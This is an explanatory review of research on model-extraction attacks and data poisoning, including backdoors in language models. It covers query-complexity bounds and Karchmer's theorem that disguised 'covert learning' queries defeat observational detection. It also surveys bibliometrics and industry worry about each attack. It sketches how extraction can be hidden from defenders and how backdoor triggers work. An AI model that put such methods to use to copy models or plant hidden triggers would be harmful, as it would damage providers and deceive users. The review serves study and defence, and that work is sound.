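Any useful prediction service gives its customers correctly labelled examples, which are what a learning algorithm needs. If the service gives unaltered answers to 99% of honest customers' queries, an attacker whose queries look like theirs will also get training data that is 99% unaltered.

A standard result from learning theory puts a number on how many answers are enough. If the target is one of N possible functions, and the attacker can find a function that agrees with all the answers, then

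n = (1/ε) · ( ln N + ln(1/δ) )

random queries are enough to keep the copy's rate of disagreement below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A model that 1,000 bits can describe is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. With ε and δ both at 1%, about 70,000 queries are enough.

For large models, this guarantee is far too pessimistic to be useful. The formula gives nearly 8 trillion queries for a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, but attackers have made useful copies with thousands. The formula also leaves out the computing time needed to find a matching function, which could be impractically long even with enough data. The theory therefore shows that a provider can't rely on withholding information while answering unlimited questions accurately, but it doesn't prove that every model is easy to steal.

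*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) describes the trade-off between the attacker's benefit and the honest user's as a curve for each pair of attack and defence. Calculating the best possible curve for different measures of error remains an open problem. A defence can do better than a uniform trade-off only if it can distinguish attackers from customers.

### Karchmer's result

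In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), Ari Karchmer studies whether a defence can reliably tell attackers from honest clients by looking only at their queries. He considers any efficient algorithm that accepts or rejects a client based on its queries. Such a defence is "complete" if honest clients can use the service freely, and "sound" if it stops attackers from copying the model.

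He proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no such defence can have both properties when the target can be any decision tree of moderate size. An attacker can choose queries that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest client's, and still use the answers to reconstruct the tree. Linking all of an attacker's accounts wouldn't help, because no efficient test can distinguish the full set of queries from an honest client's either.

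The attack uses a method called covert learning, which Karchmer developed earlier with Ran Canetti. It relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings. For each one, they also publish whether it shares an odd number of 1s with the secret, but a fixed fraction of these answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe that nobody can efficiently find the secret, or even tell the answers from coin tosses. The attacker uses this kind of noise to disguise chosen queries as random ones, then interprets the model's responses using the secret, which the defender doesn't know.

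The theorem rules out a general guarantee that detection will work, but it doesn't show that every model is vulnerable. In the main result, honest queries are random strings of bits, which are much easier to imitate than realistic photographs or conversations. Karchmer extends the attack to some less uniform queries, but only for simpler models that depend on a few input features. Nobody has turned covert learning into a practical attack on a commercial language model.

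The theorem also assumes that the service answers accepted clients truthfully and that the defender sees only their queries. It therefore does not cover defences that alter the answers, or those that use payment details, identity checks or IP addresses, which AI companies used to attribute the 2026 campaigns.

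## How much has been published, and the comparison with data poisoning

Researchers have probably published more on data poisoning than on model stealing, especially for federated learning. It is unknown whether work on model stealing has also grown more slowly. Testing this would require yearly counts of papers on both attacks, collected from the same databases under the same rules, and a search found no study that had done this.

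A smaller field can have a higher growth rate than a larger one. If one field goes from 10 papers a year to 30 while another goes from 100 to 200, the first triples while the second only doubles, even though the second adds five times as many papers.

*A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning* (Paracha and Arshad, 2024) may be the nearest thing to a direct comparison. Paracha and Arshad analysed publications from 2000 to 2023 in the Scopus database and compared the attacks. Their abstract gives no figure for either model stealing or poisoning. It reports a 40% rise in publications on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, but the periods it compares overlap. The data are available from Paracha and Arshad on request, so another researcher might be able to use them to make the comparison.

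Other studies are too small or too broad to show a yearly trend for one attack. *Exploring research and tools in ai security* (2025) maps only 123 studies across the whole of AI security. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University covers far more articles, but its figures don't separate one attack from another. It lists 8,984 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024 with an author in China. This is 27% of the world total, which implies about 33,000 articles worldwide. China's output grew by 105% over the period, while that of the United States fell by 9%.

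### What surveys of model stealing counted

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues covers more than 100 papers, including preprints, that propose an attack or a defence or compare earlier methods. It excludes near-duplicates and papers that use a known stealing attack only as a step towards something else, such as fooling the original model. These exclusions make sense in a survey of methods, but they mean the total understates how often researchers steal models in their experiments.

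The survey covers one paper from 2005 and mostly work published since 2016. Attack papers came first, and defence papers have caught up in volume since 2018. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 76 attack papers and 36 defence papers in the survey.

The literature has kept growing. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues includes 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, more than the 76 attack papers of every kind in the 2023 survey. The two reviews followed different rules, so the difference doesn't measure how fast the literature grew.

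Only about 50 of the 97 papers study anything other than image classifiers, so a yearly trend for encoders, graph networks or reinforcement learning would depend on a few papers.

Even the work on image classifiers has large gaps. Of the 24 scenarios in the 2025 review, a third had at most one paper and more than half had at most three. The least studied attackers have images from the target's subject area but not its training images, although Oliynyk and colleagues think this may be the most realistic case. They also found no substitute-training attack in which the target reveals explanations or gradients and the attacker has other images but not the original data.

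### What surveys of poisoning counted

Research on poisoning began at about the same time as research on model stealing. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviews more than 80 papers. It dates the first work on poisoning to the mid-2000s and finds that the subject became widely studied in the late 2010s, much as model stealing did.

The two surveys are of similar length, but the two fields may still differ in size, because a survey's total depends partly on how many papers its authors had time to read. Oliynyk and colleagues observe that general surveys of machine learning security usually mention model stealing briefly and concentrate on evasion and poisoning, which suggests that other researchers saw model stealing as a smaller subject.

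Poisoning research has since grown through work on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with training so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) dates the first backdoor attacks to 2017 and the first defences to 2018. It found very few backdoor defences at AI and security conferences before 2020, then a marked rise from 2021. Defences against model stealing were already catching up with attacks in 2018, so the literature on backdoor defences developed later.

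For *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) searched abstracts and introductions for keywords, then selected 65 papers by hand. They count any attack on a language model's training or fine-tuning as poisoning, including attacks where the attacker changes the training procedure and hands the victim a finished model, even if the training data are untouched. A narrower definition of data poisoning would give a lower total.

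### Federated learning

Research on the security of federated learning is plentiful. ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists eight large, fast-growing groups of papers that involve both AI and cybersecurity. The biggest, on privacy and security in federated learning, has 5,020 papers from the previous five years. The fastest-growing is on the security and safety of language models. ETO forms these groups from papers that cite one another and use similar wording, so each covers many attacks and defences.

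Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, give a better idea of what research on federated learning covers. They ran 59 search queries in several research databases, screened 2,002 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 217. Their abstract names poisoning among the main threats but doesn't mention model stealing.

The searches may have contributed to this imbalance. The survey's example queries include "federated learning data poisoning" and "federated learning backdoor attacks", but none is about stealing. A more general query, "federated learning attacks", could still have found papers on stealing, and the survey's list of abbreviations includes two kinds of free rider. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also kept only papers with an "impact score" above 5, which may have excluded less prominent topics.

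The survey is good evidence that poisoning is a central concern in federated learning, but it can't show the ratio of poisoning papers to stealing papers or which literature is growing faster.

### The largest collection on language models

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, had a language model extract attacks from 932 papers in a database run by the company Promptfoo. In 863 of them, it found at least one attack on a finished model:

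| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 |
| July–December 2023 | 42 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 |
| January–June 2026 | 259 |

The last figure is incomplete because Iyer and colleagues accessed the database on 10 April 2026. They also checked the database against another survey's references and found that it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers within its scope. Some of the growth in the table could therefore come from changes in how Promptfoo collects papers.

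The collection can't be used to compare model stealing with poisoning, because Iyer and colleagues excluded the 414 types of training attack they identified from their analysis. Their classification of the remaining attacks has 507 categories, of which 6 are for extracting a model or its architecture.

The 414 and the 6 are not comparable, because a single category can hold dozens of separately named attacks and the 414 types haven't been classified the same way. The language model was also instructed to ignore training attacks, so 414 may be far too low.

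The collection suggests that model stealing is a small part of research on attacking finished language models. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules, appears in 712 papers, while information disclosure, which includes leaked prompts and training data as well as stolen models, appears in 55.

### Why poisoning might have more papers

In federated learning, the most convincing explanation for the greater focus on poisoning is that clients usually hold the whole model already. They have little reason to steal it, but they can still poison it by sending harmful updates, so researchers who study dishonest clients will tend to work on poisoning. This explanation doesn't apply when a company sells access to a model through an API, because its customers don't already have the model and usually have no direct part in training it.

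Backdoors probably explain more of the difference for other models. A backdoor gives researchers many things to vary, including the trigger, the behaviour it causes and the amount of poisoned data. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 39 deal with making the attack hard to notice, 35 deal with whether it survives defences, and some do both. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also describes research expanding from attacks that simply reduce accuracy to backdoors, federated systems, language models and models that keep learning from new data. How much this adds to the poisoning literature depends on whether backdoors are counted as part of it.

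The cost of querying closed models is a weaker explanation. Researchers can avoid it by attacking models they trained themselves, as most of the image studies did. Some attacks on commercial models have also been cheap, including the theft of the last layer of two OpenAI models. Poisoning experiments also cost money, since researchers normally have to train or fine-tune a model on the poisoned data. Cost probably limits large tests on leading commercial models more than it limits the number of papers.

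Keyword searches may also miss recent work on model stealing, because newer papers on language models often use the term "distillation" instead. A title search for "model stealing" or "model extraction" won't find *Antidistillation Sampling* or *The Distillation Game*, although both are about preventing unauthorised copying. Oliynyk and colleagues list seven other names for the attack in older papers, including "copy attack", "mimicking attack" and "reverse-engineering attack".

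Adding "distillation" to the search creates the opposite problem of including irrelevant papers, because most distillation is legitimate. Anyone counting the papers would have to check whether each teacher model's owner had given permission, and this information is missing from many papers. Naming is also a problem in other areas. For example, Iyer and colleagues found one popular attack on language models under 29 different names.

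This last explanation affects the claim about growth the most. If much of the recent work on model stealing appears under "distillation", a keyword count could show slow growth in 2025 and 2026 even though research was growing quickly.

### Attacks and defences

Zhang is mainly concerned with a different imbalance, between papers that attack AI systems and papers that defend them. The main data come from 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are surveys that organise an area of security research. Zhang manually classified the work they cite and, after removing duplicates, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

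The ratio varies widely between surveys of model stealing:

| Subject of the survey | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing in general | 76 | 36 | 2.1 |
| Stealing neural networks through physical side channels | 70 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Stealing models from phones and other devices | 30 | 26 | 1.2 |

None of the surveys in Zhang's collection is devoted to poisoning. In the 2022 poisoning survey, about 65% of the papers cover attacks and 46% cover defences, including 11% that cover both, so there are about 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Research on poisoning may therefore be more evenly divided between attacks and defences than research on model stealing, but the surveys used different rules, and the model-stealing surveys appeared too early to include the anti-distillation defences of 2025 and 2026.

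Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defence in a second group of surveys. This figure exaggerates the imbalance because it weights small and large surveys equally. It also leaves out a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers on machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model. Together, all 16 surveys with both counts cover 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, or about 1.45 attacks per defence.

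The choice of surveys also matters in the main collection. One survey of attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that a survey's citations reflect its authors' view of the field, not everything researchers have published.

In the main collection, the numbers of attack and defence papers both stayed low until about 2015. Attack papers then outnumbered defence papers, with the widest gap in 2021. Both counts fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes mostly to the time it takes to write and publish a survey. The same delay would distort any comparison of recent work on stealing and poisoning that relies on survey references.

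Zhang suggests several reasons for the shortage of defences. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand attackers who adapt to it. Companies may also have good defences that they don't publish. This is plausible for model stealing, since Anthropic and OpenAI described their countermeasures in 2026 without enough information for outsiders to reproduce them.

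Zhang's conclusion that the field should reward defence research more doesn't depend on a one-to-one ratio of attack to defence papers. A single defence can stop many attacks, and a weak one adds to the count without protecting anyone. For model stealing, the bigger problem is that many published defences fail when the attacker adapts.

### What practitioners worry about

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) cites a 2020 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that practitioners were most concerned about model theft and poisoning. The 2021 paper adds that academics had mostly studied evasion. If researchers had followed companies' concerns, they would have published more on both stealing and poisoning.

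A later survey found more concern about poisoning. Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners to rate several attacks:

| Attack | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 |
| Evasion | 1.99 |
| Backdoors | 1.76 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 |

The difference in average rating between poisoning and model stealing is larger than chance would likely produce, but the difference between backdoors and model stealing is not, even though researchers have written a great deal about backdoors. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.79 for model stealing.

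How much practitioners worry about an attack doesn't show how easy it is to carry out. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses a survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and three co-authors to compare the access that attacks require with the access that real systems allow. Its summary uses "rare" for poisoning and backdoor attacks in which less than 10% of the training data can be altered, and gives a figure of more than 33% for model stealing with fewer than 100 queries.

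By this measure, the conditions for model stealing were more common than those for poisoning, even though practitioners had rated poisoning higher a year earlier. But most published attacks on neural networks need more than 100 queries. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on stealing models without query access and on how the number of queries needed depends on the model's complexity.

These surveys all predate the distillation campaigns reported in 2026. Practitioners who train language models might now rank model stealing much higher, but a company that uses a small model internally might have no more reason to worry than before.

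### Do paper counts track harm?

Research on attacks can grow long before the attacks become common. *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, a Dark Reading article from before the rise of chatbots, reported that one repository had gained nearly 2,000 papers on attacking AI over a decade, while real attacks were "not yet numerous". Researchers only need a model to test an attack on, but criminals and competitors also need a motive and access.

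The labs accused in 2026 reportedly relied on sending a large number of requests, and had little need for the parameter-recovery methods or image generators that much of the academic literature covers. Their main technical obstacle was getting enough access without losing their accounts.

Attackers seem to have been ahead of the published research in at least one case. OpenAI says people were trying to extract its models' encrypted reasoning more than a month before the date on the outside researchers' paper about the technique.
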